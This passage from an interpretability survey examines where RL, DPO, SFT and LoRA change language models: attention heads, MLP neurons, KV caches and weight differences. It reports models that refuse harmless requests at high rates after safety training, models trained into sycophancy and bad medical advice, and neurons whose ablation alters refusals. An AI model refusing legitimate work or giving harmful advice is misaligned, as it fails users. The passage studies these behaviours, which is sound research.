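They swapped the six layers directly below the lowest reader (layers 10 to 15 in Tulu-3-8B and 12 to 17 in OLMo-2-7B). For cues in which the user suggests an answer, this moved 61% to 73% of the difference. The table shows the results of giving the RL checkpoint the DPO checkpoint's patterns, and of doing the reverse.

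| Layers swapped | Tulu: DPO into RL | Tulu: RL into DPO | OLMo: DPO into RL | OLMo: RL into DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six middle layers | 72% | 73% | 61% | 62% |
| Layer 17, with Tulu's main writer | 68% | 64% | – | – |
| Six middle layers and layer 17 | 88% | 89% | – | – |
| Three reader layers | −29% | −27% | 53% | 52% |

Gupta and colleagues decided in advance that the middle layers should move more than twice as much of the difference as any control set that avoided both the middle and reader layers. Tulu failed this test because some of the random control sets included layer 17 and moved 63% to 74% of the difference. The researchers then drew 20 new random sets of six layers for each model, also avoiding layer 17 in Tulu, and none moved as much as 30% in either direction. These later controls rule out the idea that swapping any six layers would have the same effect. They are weaker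 evidence than a pass on the original test, because the researchers chose to exclude layer 17 based on results from the same questions.

The strong result for layer 17 is compatible with the one for the middle layers. The donor's attention pattern in layer 17 already reflects whatever changed in the layers below, so the two swaps partly transfer the same change. This would explain why their combined effect is 88% to 89%, when their separate effects add up to far more than 100%.

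The swap also involves many more heads than the eight that reverse flips. Six layers of Tulu-3-8B contain 192 heads, or 19% of the total, and none of the readers is among them. Adjusting the attention of only the three readers to match the other checkpoint did not move Tulu's susceptibility towards that checkpoint's at all, and moved OLMo's about 36% of the way. A few heads are enough to undo caving, but there is no evidence that so few account for what RL added.

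Swapping only the queries in the middle layers moved 46% to 57% of the difference, more than swapping only the keys or only the values. This doesn't show that RL changed the query weights in those layers, because a change in an earlier layer can also alter the queries.

The results also depend on the answer format. When Gupta and colleagues asked open questions in which the user stated a wrong belief, patching the same heads reversed 15.6% of flips in Gemma-2-2B, compared with 1.3% to 7.1% for random sets of heads. In Llama-3.1-8B, it reversed four of 56 flips, one more than the best random set. An assistant's manner appears mostly in free text, where these heads have only a small role, so the multiple-choice figures may be a poor guide to how concentrated that manner is in a few heads.

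### Heads that read an empty thinking block

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, found a case where single heads account for a large share of a change made by RL. They studied Qwen3 models, which can either reason at length before answering or answer directly. For direct answers, the prompt template adds an empty thinking block, four tokens that open and immediately close a space for reasoning.

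Zhu and colleagues trained three of these post-trained models in direct mode on mathematics, using GRPO, an RL method that favours answers scoring better than the model's other answers to the same question. The 8B model's accuracy on 90 competition problems rose from 17% to 43%, compared with 74% for the original model in thinking mode. Its answers also grew from about 2,700 to 7,200 tokens and contained more phrases such as "wait". The researchers suspected that RL had partly reactivated the thinking mode.

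To test this, they ran the original model on the same text in both modes and called the average difference in activations v. They called the change that RL made in direct mode δ, and measured how far it went towards thinking mode:

α = (δ · v) / (v · v).

A value of 0 means no movement towards thinking mode, and 1 means movement equal to the full difference between the modes. RL moved the 8B model by 0.56.

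Around 90% of heads gave the empty block less than 1% of their attention, and only five to seven heads in each model gave it 10% or more. When the researchers blocked attention to the empty block in the 5% of heads that attended to it most, the original 8B model moved by 0.78 towards thinking mode. Doing the same in random heads moved the model by 0.03.

They then copied the output of one head at a time from the RL-trained model into the original and measured what share of RL's shift each copy reproduced.

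| Model | Share of RL's shift from the strongest head | That head's attention to the empty block |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 44% | 25.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 37% | 27.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 54% | 18.7% |

At each model size, the three strongest heads in this test were all among the 5% that attended most to the block. Three heads picked at random would include 0.1 of these on average. Much of RL's shift therefore passes through the same heads that keep the model in direct mode. However, the shares of all the heads tested add up to 250% in the 8B model and −40% in the smallest, so they can't be read as fractions of a whole.

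These figures describe a shift in activations on recorded text, and the researchers did not test whether copying the heads improves accuracy. They measured accuracy in a different experiment, where they swapped values between the models along eight residual-stream directions that separate the two modes, at every layer but the last. Giving the RL-trained 8B model the original model's values lowered its accuracy from 41.1% to 24.4%, removing 75% of the gain from RL. Giving the original model the RL-trained model's values transferred 50% of the gain. Swapping values along the eight directions with the most variation instead removed 22% of the gain and transferred 25%. Like other residual-stream results, these don't show that the gain depends on the heads in the table.

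Like Armstrong's yes/no experiment, this is an especially favourable case for heads, because the two modes differ only in a few prompt tokens. A warm tone or a habit of giving advice is not so obviously tied to particular tokens.

### Behaviour that moves with the prompt

A KV cache stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens so that a model doesn't have to recompute them as it writes. Having one model write its answer using another model's cache can show whether fine-tuning changed how the model processes the prompt or how it writes the reply.

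Loos and Eberle (2026), in *KV-Cache Patching*, did this with 12 behaviours they had trained into three instruction-tuned models with LoRA. Some were response conventions, such as always answering in German or refusing harmless requests. Others were dispositions, such as sycophancy or emergent misalignment. The rest were capabilities, such as extracting records from text or converting Georgian spelling into phonetic symbols.

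The original model mostly adopted the conventions when given the tuned model's cache, and the tuned model mostly lost them when given the original's. The dispositions also largely transferred, but often only if the transplant included the last token of the prompt or the tokens of the reply. For example, a version of Qwen2.5-7B trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 7.2% of the time. The original model gave none on its own, but gave them 4.8% of the time with the tuned model's cache for the prompt and reply. The capabilities mostly did not transfer, except partly for the phonetic tasks, so they depend on the tuned weights while the model writes its reply.

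Loos and Eberle also extended the transplanted cache one token at a time. For the conventions and dispositions, much of the shift came from a few tokens in the system prompt and chat template, which are the same in every training example. The assistant persona direction that OpenAI found in GPT-4o is likewise most active at the marker that opens each assistant message. Fine-tuning may therefore store a general instruction at these fixed positions, which later tokens read through attention. The experiment does not show which heads are involved, because the cache contains the keys and values of every head.

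The learning rate changed the result even when the data and objective stayed the same. At a rate of 0.00001, a version of Qwen2.5-7B trained to answer in German stopped doing so when it used the original model's cache. At ten times that rate, it still answered in German 64% of the time, and at twenty times, 86%. At every LoRA learning rate in this comparison, the tuned model's cache made the original model answer in German at least 78% of the time. Higher rates therefore seem to have added a way to produce the behaviour that doesn't depend on the tuned model's cache, without removing the one that does. Full fine-tuning had a similar effect at about an eighth of the learning rate, but at the highest rates its cache transferred much less of the behaviour to the original model. Two training methods could therefore seem to work through different parts of a model only because one used a higher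 learning rate.

### Where a change sits and where it takes effect

A transplanted output can carry a change that training made elsewhere, like the output of head D in the politeness example. To separate a component's own change from changes in its input, suppose an output matrix W receives the input x before training. After training, the matrix is W + ΔW and the input is x′. The output has changed by

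W(x′ − x) + ΔW x′.

The first term comes from the old weights acting on the change in the input, and the second from the change in the weights. As a hypothetical example with single numbers, if W is 10 and x is 1, and training raises the weight by 0.001 while earlier layers raise the input by 0.1, the first term is 1 and the second is 0.0011. Transplanting this output would transfer the whole change of 1.0011, although the component's own update contributed only 0.0011 of it.

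Zhu and colleagues found that the first term accounted for more than 99% of their 8B model's shift towards thinking mode. They point out that this is typical when the effects of a small update build up through a large network, so it does not show that RL only reused old abilities. Given this result, the 44% carried by one head is poor evidence that RL changed that head.

A more extreme test, an exploratory experiment from 2026, began with a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained to give bad medical advice. According to the write-up, the training used a LoRA placed only on an output matrix in the MLP. The experimenter divided the model into 784 heads and 224 slices of MLP, then searched for a set of outputs to copy back from the original model. The search selected 17 heads in layers 12 to 19 and no MLP slices. Patching these heads raised the number of safe answers from three to 27 out of 36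 medical questions, compared with 30 for the original model. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, patching 14 components found by a similar search raised safe answers from three to 19 out of 30, compared with 24 for the original.

If the LoRA changed only MLP weights, the weights of the 17 heads stayed the same. The heads must have been passing on a signal from altered MLPs earlier in the network, and replacing their outputs blocked it. Using this kind of patching to find where fine-tuning changed the model would then have wrongly identified these heads.

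The LoRA may not have been so limited. The search started with a shortlist of 200 components, ranked by how much the LoRA had changed each one. If it had changed no attention weights, every head would have scored zero and could have made the shortlist only if fewer than 200 MLP slices had changed. The model came from a published collection whose developers also have a recipe that trains the attention matrices. Loos and Eberle used that recipe for their own models. If this model was trained that way, the heads' own weights may have changed too.

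The repair may not have been specific to medical advice either. Transplanting the heads also raised the model's margin on unrelated science questions by 4.3 points, compared with 0.2 for a random set of the same number of heads. The experimenter used a language model to judge the answers. The experimenter also did not copy the heads in the opposite direction, so it is unknown whether doing so would make the original model give bad advice.

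The weight-copying experiments by Gupta and colleagues are firmer evidence for the same gap, because in one of their tests copying did change behaviour. Transplanting activations can find a good place to block or restore a behaviour, but finding what training changed requires comparing the weights themselves.

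## Measuring which weights fine-tuning moves

Subtracting the base model's weights from the tuned model's requires no prompts and no particular behaviour to test. But it requires a rule for when a weight counts as changed, and the choice of rule can determine the result.

As an invented example, take five weights from a matrix whose weights have a standard deviation of 0.02.

| Before training | After training | Size of change |
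|---|---|---|
| 0.010000 | 0.010000 | 0 |
| −0.000300 | −0.000302 | 0.000002 |
| 0.004000 | 0.004030 | 0.00003 |
| 0.020000 | 0.019910 | 0.00009 |
| −0.035000 | −0.035150 | 0.00015 |

Fine-tuning changed 80% of the weights if we count any difference, 60% if we ignore differences of up to 0.00001, and none if we ignore differences smaller than 0.0002, which is 1% of the standard deviation here. The last two thresholds come from two studies that reach opposite conclusions about RL.

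### How many weights RL changes

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared public checkpoints from before and after RL, a term they also use for preference methods such as DPO. They counted a weight as unchanged if it differed by no more than 0.00001. In their main comparison, RL left between 68.5% and 96.0% of weights unchanged. The figure was 86.0% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by RL directly from a base model for more than 8,000 steps. By contrast, SFT left only 6% to 15% of weights unchanged in three models.

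The choice of tolerance greatly affects the results for some of these models and barely affects them for others. When Mukherjee and colleagues lowered it to 0.00000001, the share of weights counted as changed rose from 4% to 28% for a model trained with KTO, a preference method, and from 19% to 48% for a model trained with PPO, an RL method. For DeepSeek's mathematics model, it stayed at about 32%. Even at the higher tolerance, 47% of the weights changed in one model trained with the preference method ORPO, well outside the paper's headline range.

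The difference between SFT and RL depends largely on the training data. One version of SFT, in which the model writes several answers and trains only on the good ones, left about 90% of weights unchanged, as RL does. DPO on data unlike the model's own output left only 7% to 8% unchanged, as ordinary SFT does. The researchers conclude that weights move less when the model was already likely to produce the training text. Many RL recipes include a penalty for drifting from the original model, but it made almost no difference. With the penalty, 69.8% of weights stayed the same, compared with 68.8% without it. The researchers did not test the learning rate separately, although Loos and Eberle found that this setting alone could change how a tuned model produces a behaviour.

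### Do different runs change the same weights?

Mukherjee and colleagues also compared which weights changed in different runs from the same starting model. They varied the random seed, then the training data, and finally the seed, data and algorithm together. The last comparison was between DPO and PRIME, an RL method that rewards the steps of a solution as well as the final answer. The table shows their results converted to shares of all the weights in the model.

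| What differed between the two runs | Changed in each run | Changed in both | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random seed | 36.7%, 36.7% | 22.2% | 13.5% |
| Training data | 36.7%, 14.6% | 9.8% | 5.4% |
| Seed, data and algorithm | 12.9%, 23.0% | 7.6% | 3.0% |

The sets of weights that different training runs change overlap 1.6 to 2.6 times as much as they would by chance. PRIME changed 59.1% of the weights that DPO changed, and DPO changed 33.2% of the weights that PRIME changed. The researchers take this as a sign that the pretrained model contains a partly transferable subnetwork that different training runs update.

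The chance figures assume that every weight is equally likely to change, which is doubtful because of how computers store weights. All the models in the study use bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with only two or three significant digits. Neighbouring values are about 0.00012 apart near 0.02, but about 0.0000005 apart near 0.0001. Training software usually accumulates small updates in a more precise copy of the weights and rounds that copy when it saves the model. A weight of 0.02 must then move by about 0.00006 before its saved value changes, while a much smaller weight can move far less and still change. In the DPO runs for which Mukherjee and colleagues list their settings, the peak learning rate was 0.0000005. A standard optimiser takes steps roughly the size of the learning rate, so the weight of 0.02 would need more than a hundred steps in the same direction to change.

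Rounding could therefore make two unrelated runs appear to change the same weights. Suppose half the weights are small and have a 40% chance of registering a change, while the other half are large and have a 5% chance. Each run changes 22.5% of the weights, so the simple formula predicts an overlap of 5.1%. The expected overlap is (0.4² + 0.05²)/2, or 8.1%. That is 1.6 times as much, even though the runs share only their starting weights. A fairer baseline would compare weights of similar size. Without one, the overlap shows that some weights are more likely to change than others, but not that those weights have a shared function.

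Rounding could also exaggerate the difference between SFT and RL. If RL moves most weights by slightly less than half the gap between neighbouring values, nearly all of them will appear unchanged, while SFT that moves them three times as far will appear to change nearly all of them.

A training experiment gives better evidence that the changed weights are enough. Mukherjee and colleagues recorded which weights had changed by the end of a run, then returned to the starting model and trained only those weights on the same data. The average test score was 41.9 with DPO, compared with 40.3 for ordinary training, and 72.2 with PRIME, compared with 69.8. The resulting models matched the ordinarily trained models in 94.0% of weights for DPO and 90.5% for PRIME, but much of that match is automatic because the frozen weights are the same in both. The researchers report no run that trained a random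 set of weights of the same size, so other sets might have worked equally well.

### Why few weights does not mean few heads

Even if RL changes only a fifth of the weights, those weights are spread across the whole network. Mukherjee and colleagues examined one DPO model and one PRIME model and found that a similar share of the weights had changed in nearly every layer and matrix. The only clear exception was the normalisation layers (which rescale the residual stream), where the weights hardly changed.

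In the DPO version of Tulu-3-8B, 18.6% of weights changed. Each of the model's 1,024 heads has 524,288 query weights. If the changes are spread evenly, about 97,000 query weights changed in each head, plus weights in its other matrices. A subnetwork in this sense includes weights from every head, which is almost the opposite of the claim that fine-tuning acts on a few heads.

The changes are also nearly full rank. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in it, so a change confined to a few directions has a low rank. In the four models the researchers measured, the average rank of the changes was more than 99% of the maximum.

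This is weaker evidence of a complex change than it sounds, because rank counts a tiny direction just as much as a large one, and rounding can raise it. Suppose that training changes four weights in proportion to

(4, 2)
(2, 1).

The second row is half the first, so the rank is 1. If the smallest change disappears in rounding, the matrix becomes

(4, 2)
(2, 0),

which has rank 2. Training may therefore have pushed the weights in a few main directions even though the saved difference has nearly full rank. That would still not pick out a few heads, because a single direction in a query matrix can involve all the heads in the layer.

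Counting changed weights also doesn't measure their effect. A thousand changed weights in one head could matter more than a million elsewhere, so a behavioural change could depend on a few heads even though the changed weights are spread evenly. But because they are spread evenly, the sparsity of the update is not evidence that it does.

### A diffuse change or a small subnetwork?

In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a practitioner's book about training on one or a few GPUs, Verma (2026) rejects the idea of a subnetwork. He used RL to train Qwen3-14B on mathematics with full fine-tuning and Qwen3-32B with LoRA. He counted a weight as changed only if it moved by more than 1% of the standard deviation of its matrix. No weight in either model moved that far, and he describes the update as "a diffuse field of tiny shifts".

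Verma's measurement supports the claim that the changes are tiny, but not that they are diffuse. Both Verma's result and Mukherjee and colleagues' can be true, because in a matrix with a standard deviation of 0.02, Verma's threshold is twenty times higher than theirs. If RL moved a fifth of the weights by 0.0001 and left the rest unchanged, every change would fall below Verma's threshold, yet the update would be as sparse as Mukherjee and colleagues claim.

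A count of exactly zero is also hard to reconcile with bfloat16. For a weight three standard deviations from zero, the smallest possible change in that format is more than 1% of the standard deviation. If Verma compared bfloat16 checkpoints of the 14B model, none of these large weights can have changed. If he compared more precise copies, he and Mukherjee and colleagues measured different quantities, because rounding to bfloat16 would erase many of the changes visible in a more precise copy.

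A better test would rank the weights by how far fine-tuning moved them and check whether the top 5% or 10% are responsible for the new behaviour. Verma proposes this test but leaves it for later work. Adding up the changes within each head would also make the test relevant to the claim that fine-tuning acts on a few attention heads.

### Attention or MLPs?

Researchers also disagree about which kind of component changes more. In *Perturbation Probing*, Liu, Li and Wu (2026) compared Qwen2.5-7B with its instruction-tuned version and found that every change above a minimum size (the "salience floor") was in the attention matrices. Sun and colleagues, who work mainly with Llama models, report larger average changes in MLPs, especially in the gating weights that control how strongly each neuron responds.

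The other two studies fall between these positions, as the table shows.

| Study | Models compared | Measure | Where the change was larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, base and instruction-tuned | Changes above a minimum size | Attention only |
| Sun and colleagues | Mainly Llama, base and instruction-tuned | Average relative change | MLPs |
| Verma | Qwen3-14B, before and after RL on mathematics | Relative change | Attention, by 7% |
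| Mukherjee and colleagues | One DPO model and one PRIME model | Share of weights changed | About equal |

The choice of measure could explain much of the conflict. Suppose training changes one in every hundred attention weights by 0.003 and leaves the others alone, while it changes every MLP weight by 0.0004. If we count only changes above 0.001, they are all in attention. But the average change is larger in the MLPs, at 0.0004 compared with 0.00003 in attention. The root-mean-square change, which gives large changes more influence, is also larger in the MLPs, at 0.0004 compared with 0.0003.

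The salience floor could matter just as much, and Liu and colleagues give no value for it where they report the comparison. A high floor might leave only a few extreme weights, and a lower one might include many MLP weights. Even so, the result is striking because the MLPs in Qwen2.5-7B contain nearly seven times as many weights as the attention blocks. If large changes occurred at the same rate everywhere, about 87% of them would be in MLPs.

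The models may also differ. Alibaba and Meta used different data and training recipes, and each used more than one method to produce its instruction-tuned version. Separating these explanations would require applying both measures to the same pair of models at several thresholds. This would be easy, since both checkpoints of Qwen2.5-7B are public and the comparison requires only subtraction.

### Neurons that matter without having changed

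Liu and colleagues were looking for the neurons behind refusal, and their weight comparison shows how far those neurons can be from the weights that training moved. They defined a refusal gap, the average score of typical refusal openings such as "Sorry" minus that of compliant openings such as "Sure". They then ran harmful prompts with the dangerous keywords intact and again with letters swapped, and scored each neuron as

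Iₙ = cₙ × Δaₙ.

Here Δaₙ is the change in the neuron's activity between the two prompts, and cₙ measures how strongly its output weights push towards refusal. A neuron scores highly only if it both reacts to the keyword and affects the choice between refusing and complying.

Ablating the 50 highest-scoring neurons in the tuned Qwen2.5-7B lowered the refusal gap by 56.9%, but none of those neurons' weights had changed by more than the salience floor. The gap was already about 4 in the base model and rose to about 16 after tuning. Liu and colleagues infer that post-training altered attention so that it sent stronger signals through existing neurons. This is plausible, but they did not test it by copying the altered attention weights into the base model. Small changes to many MLP weights could also have contributed.

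These neurons mainly control how the model phrases a refusal. In Qwen3-4B, where the researchers studied the effect in detail, ablating 50 neurons changed the form of 80% of replies to 520 harmful requests, but only three replies complied, and those contained disclaimers. Usually the model replaced "I'm unable to assist" with a warning that the request was illegal or unethical. For this part of an assistant's manner, at least, changing a small set of neurons is enough to change the wording without removing the underlying caution.

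### Copying weights instead of comparing them

Weight Patching, the method that Sun and colleagues use to test the effect of a weight change, has four steps:

1. Give the tuned model pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they contain an instruction, such as to answer in capital letters. Average the difference between the two activations at each layer.
2. Add each layer's average difference to the base model's activations. Choose the layer where this does most to restore the instructed behaviour, and use its direction as the target.
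3. Copy one component's weights from the tuned model into the base model. For a neuron, copy all its input and output weights. For a head, copy only the query and output weights.
4. Run the altered base model on a prompt with the instruction, and measure how much of the gap between the two models it closes along the target direction.

The prompt is the same before and after the copy, and all the other weights belong to the base model, so a high score must come from the component's own weights.

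Testing every neuron in this way is very slow. For Llama-3.1-8B, it took more than five days, so the researchers also used an approximation that took about five seconds:

effect ≈ Σ Δθₚ × (∂F/∂θₚ) / gap.

For each weight p in the component, Δθₚ is the change that training made, and ∂F/∂θₚ is how sensitive the target measure F is to that weight. Suppose, for example, that the gap is 0.1 and a component has three weights. The first moved by 0.002 and has a sensitivity of 5, so it contributes 0.01. The second moved by −0.001 and has a sensitivity of 3, so it contributes −0.003. The third moved by 0.01, five times as far as the first, but has a sensitivity of zero, so it contributes nothing. The contributions add up to 0.007, so the component closes an estimated 7% of the gap.

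The approximation is good enough to produce a shortlist but not a final ranking. It found about two thirds of the top 20 heads that exact copying found. For the top 1,000 neurons, the overlap was 80% in a 3-billion-parameter model, 53% in one with 8 billion and 49% in one with 13 billion.

### Neurons hold the change and heads pass it on

In the capital-letters task, the early components that Weight Patching found were mostly neurons. Cross-model patching identified middle-layer heads. Ablating a few of these heads badly damaged performance, but restoring them alone in the base model recovered little of the behaviour. Ablating or restoring the early neurons had larger effects. Gupta and colleagues found something similar for misleading cues, where copying early MLP weights had a large effect but copying the weights of the heads that carried the cues had almost none.

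Sun and colleagues also worked backwards from the 20 most important heads to find which neurons supplied their signals. For each head, an average of 34% to 37% of these neurons, depending on the model, were among those that Weight Patching had found directly.

However, Weight Patching favors neurons over attention heads. It copies every weight that belongs to a neuron but leaves out a head's key and value weights, because several heads share them in many newer models. In Llama-3.1-8B, the omitted weights make up a fifth of all attention weights. If training changed what information a head copies by altering its value matrix, the method would miss the change.

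Heads are also larger than neurons. In these models, the query and output matrices of one head contain about as many weights as 85 neurons. When Sun and colleagues copied the top 2,000 early neurons for a task, they therefore copied about as many weights as 23 heads contain. Those neurons are a small fraction of the hundreds of thousands in the model, but copying them is not a much smaller intervention than copying a few dozen heads.

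The researchers also found no single set of components for following instructions in general. Across the six kinds of instruction they studied, such as adding a title or avoiding commas, the top heads and neurons for one overlapped little with those for another, and copying the 2,000 neurons found for one task usually helped that task most. The researchers chose these six because steering produced a clear enough direction for each, but not for the other instructions in the test set. Instructions whose effects are spread over many directions may work differently.

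These results reduce the conflict between Liu and colleagues and Sun and colleagues but don't resolve it. Liu and colleagues studied refusal in a Qwen model, while Sun and colleagues studied formatting instructions, mostly in Llama models. Post-training could strengthen refusal by changing attention, and teach models to recognise new instructions by changing MLPs. But only Sun and colleagues tested whether the weights that changed could produce the behaviour, so the evidence that MLPs hold part of the change is stronger than the evidence that attention holds all of it.

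### Equal scores from different weight changes

LoRA complicates any count of changed weights. A rank-1 LoRA on a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns trains only 8,192 numbers, split between two vectors. The product of these vectors is added to the original weights and can change all 16.8 million of them. This update is dense by Mukherjee and colleagues' measure, even though its rank is only 1. RL with full fine-tuning can produce a sparse update of nearly full rank.

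In Verma's two runs, full fine-tuning changed the weights about seven times as much as LoRA did, relative to their original magnitude. The comparison is rough because the models had different sizes and full fine-tuning ran for twice as many steps. Full fine-tuning also changed the input embeddings and the final output matrix, which LoRA left unchanged.

Those differences may affect what a model retains. On AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, full fine-tuning lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-14B in thinking mode from 45.8% to 22.2%. A 14B model trained with LoRA scored 46.7%, which differs from the original score by no more than noise. Verma attributes the drop to changes in the embeddings and output matrix, but he did not restore those matrices to see whether accuracy recovered. The full run's extra steps and larger changes throughout the network could also explain the drop.

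A more precise comparison looks at the structure of each matrix instead of the number of changed weights. Singular value decomposition writes a matrix as a sum of simple parts:

W = Σ σᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ.

Each part reads the input along one direction, vᵢ, and writes the output along another, uᵢ. The singular value σᵢ is the part's strength. If fine-tuning only adjusts what the matrix already does, the matrix's strongest directions should stay much the same.

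In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024), Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues found that LoRA often adds strong directions to a weight matrix that do not resemble any in the original. They call these "intruder dimensions". To detect them, they compare each of the strongest singular vectors in the tuned matrix with every singular vector in the original, using cosine similarity. A vector is an intruder if its highest similarity is below a chosen cut-off.

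A simple update can create an intruder. Suppose a matrix has a hundred weak directions, each with a strength of about 1, and LoRA adds a new part with a strength of 8 that draws equally on all of them. The new part becomes one of the strongest directions in the matrix, but its similarity to each old direction is only 1/√100, or 0.1. This is below a cut-off of 0.5, so the new part counts as an intruder.

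Full fine-tuning rarely produced such directions, even when the two methods reached similar scores on the training task, so two models can be equally good at a task after quite different changes to their weights. When the researchers reduced the singular values of the intruder directions, the model recovered some of what it had forgotten from pretraining and lost little of its new skill.

Similar behaviour is not evidence that every training method acts on the same components. Intruder dimensions do not show which heads changed either, because researchers calculate them for a whole matrix. To find out whether two methods changed the same heads, researchers would have to split the matrices by head and test each part's effect on behaviour.

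## Training one model with different preference and safety methods

Most of the models compared so far came from different developers or from successive stages of one training run, so the training method was rarely the only difference. A more direct test is to train copies of one model by different methods and compare them. Two studies from 2026 do this, one for refusal and one for general preference training, but only the first measures what individual heads do.

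### What a fair comparison holds fixed

A fair comparison has to use the same starting model and training data, and match the size of the update and the resulting behaviour.

The starting model matters even when two models look alike. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compared two branches of a model, one that finished pretraining on web text and one that finished on safety material. The same DPO training, starting from matched SFT checkpoints, lowered the refusal rate on harmful prompts by 9.1 percentage points in the web-text branch and 6.8 in the safety branch. With a lower DPO learning rate, the two branches ended up close together. An apparent effect of the starting model or the method can therefore depend on how far training moved the weights, as Loos and Eberle also found when they varied the learning rate.

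The methods can't all be trained on identical data, because SFT needs one good answer per prompt, most preference methods also need a bad one, and RL generates its own answers. The closest substitute is to use the same prompts and, where possible, the same good answers.

Two models' circuits can look different simply because one model does more of something than the other. If one method produces a model that refuses 95% of harmful requests and another produces one that refuses 60%, their refusal circuits will probably differ whatever the methods are. Comparing the methods at equal behaviour avoids this problem but conflicts with keeping the update equal, since equal training usually gives unequal behaviour. The best design would save checkpoints throughout each run and compare the methods both at equal behaviour and at equal updates, which neither of the two studies does.

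### Refusal after three kinds of training

Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B to refuse harmful requests. They fully fine-tuned each model in three ways. The first was ordinary SFT. The second, reasoning-augmented SFT, used answers that begin with written reasoning about whether the request is safe. The third was ORPO, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as SFT combined with a preference penalty in a single objective:

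loss = −log p(c) − λ log σ(log[odds(c) / odds(r)]), with odds(y) = p(y) / (1 − p(y)).

Here c is the preferred answer, r is the rejected one, p is the model's average probability per token, and σ is the logistic function. The first term is the ordinary SFT loss. If p is 0.5 for the preferred answer and 0.2 for the rejected one, the odds are 1 and 0.25, their ratio is 4, and σ(log 4) is 0.8. With λ at 0.1, as in this study, the preference term adds 0.02 to an SFT loss of 0.69. ORPO is therefore mostly SFT with a small extra push away from rejected answers, so we should expect the two to produce similar models when they train on similar data.

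The training data differed considerably, though. Both kinds of SFT used 16,000 harmless prompts and 4,000 prompts from BeaverTails, a safety dataset. ORPO needs pairs of answers, so Nguyen and colleagues trained it on 11,179 BeaverTails prompts instead. That is nearly three times as many safety prompts as SFT used, with apparently none of the harmless ones. Each method made three passes through its data with the same batch size, so ORPO also made fewer updates, about 260 compared with about 470 for SFT.

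The resulting models behaved very differently. The table shows how often disguised harmful requests succeeded and how often the models refused harmless requests that sound dangerous.

| Model | Measure | Before training | SFT | Reasoning SFT | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Harmful requests that succeeded | 55.5% | 47.8% | 45.3% | 21.8% |
| Llama | Harmless requests refused | 6.0% | 59.6% | 42.8% | 34.4% |
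| Gemma | Harmful requests that succeeded | 59.1% | 44.2% | 38.6% | 3.4% |
| Gemma | Harmless requests refused | 0.4% | 36.0% | 0.8% | 31.6% |
| Qwen | Harmful requests that succeeded | 51.2% | 35.3% | 36.6% | 18.8% |
| Qwen | Harmless requests refused | 17.2% | 62.4% | 24.0% | 32.0% |

The study therefore holds the starting model and most training settings constant across methods, but not the training data for ORPO or the trained models' final behaviour. The paper describes all three starting models as base models, but "Qwen3-8B" is Alibaba's name for the post-trained version, and an appendix calls it a reasoning model with a thinking mode. If Qwen had already been post-trained, its refusal circuit may come more from Alibaba's training than from the three methods.

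### Refusal directions

To compare the trained models, Nguyen and colleagues first computed a refusal direction at each layer, the average difference in activations between harmful and harmless prompts. All three methods changed this direction, each in a different way. In every model, the SFT and ORPO directions were closer to each other than either was to the direction for reasoning-augmented SFT. In Gemma's late layers, the cosine similarity between SFT and ORPO fell only from 0.8 to 0.72. Du and colleagues had found that refusal directions change during post-training, but they could not separate the effect of the method from that of the data. In Nguyen and colleagues' study, the two kinds of SFT used the same prompts, so the added reasoning likely caused the difference between them.

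However, the reasoning may have changed when the model decides whether to refuse, rather than how it decides. After reasoning-augmented SFT, Gemma and Qwen began their replies to both harmful and harmless requests with a block of reasoning. At the end of the prompt, these models are about to write their reasoning, while an SFT model is about to refuse or comply. That difference alone could change the activations at that point. This explanation fits Llama less well, because it often refused direct harmful requests without visible reasoning but still showed the same pattern.

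### From layers to single heads

Next, the researchers looked for the components behind refusal. They paired harmful prompts with harmless ones and defined L as the score of the most probable refusal token minus that of the most probable compliance token. The search had three steps:

1. Replace the whole residual stream at one layer with its value from the harmless prompt, and measure how much L changes. Keep the five layers with the largest effects.
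2. In those layers, estimate the effect of every head and MLP by attribution patching.
3. Take the five heads with the highest estimates, together with the MLPs, and measure their effects exactly by activation patching.

Attribution patching is a simpler version of the shortcut that Owusu and colleagues used for edges. It multiplies the change in a component's output h by the sensitivity of L to that output:

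estimate = (h_harmless − h_harmful) · ∂L/∂h.

A sensitivity describes the effect of a tiny change, so it can be inaccurate for a change as large as swapping a whole output. For several MLPs in this study, the estimated and exact effects had opposite signs. The estimates also decided which heads went on to the third step, so an important head with a poor estimate could have been left out.

The exact effect is

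effect = (L_patched − L_harmful) / (L_harmless − L_harmful).

A positive effect means the component promotes refusal, and a negative one means it suppresses refusal. For example, suppose L is 4 on a harmful prompt and −6 on a harmless one. If replacing a head's output lowers L from 4 to 1, the effect is −3/−10, or 0.3. If it raises L to 7.3, the effect is 3.3/−10, or −0.33.

The table lists the component with the largest effect in each trained model, and the size of that effect where the paper's text gives it.

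| Model | SFT | Reasoning SFT | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Head 25 of layer 30 (−0.33) | MLP of layer 31 (+0.90) | MLP of layer 29 |
| Gemma | MLP of layer 40 | MLP of layer 39 (−0.44) | MLP of layer 38 |
| Qwen | MLP of layer 32 | MLP of layer 31 (−0.36) | MLP of layer 32 (+0.48) |

An attention head ranks first in only one of the nine models, and that head suppresses refusal. By contrast, Zhou and colleagues found that removing a single head made Llama-2-7b-chat much less likely to refuse.

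The MLPs lead partly because an MLP block is much larger than an attention head. In Llama-3.1-8B, one MLP block has about 170 times as many weights as the query and output matrices of one head. A fairer test would compare each MLP with the whole attention block in its layer, or each head with a similarly small group of neurons. The size difference weakens the finding that MLPs dominate, but the result still counts against the idea that one or two heads control refusal in these models.

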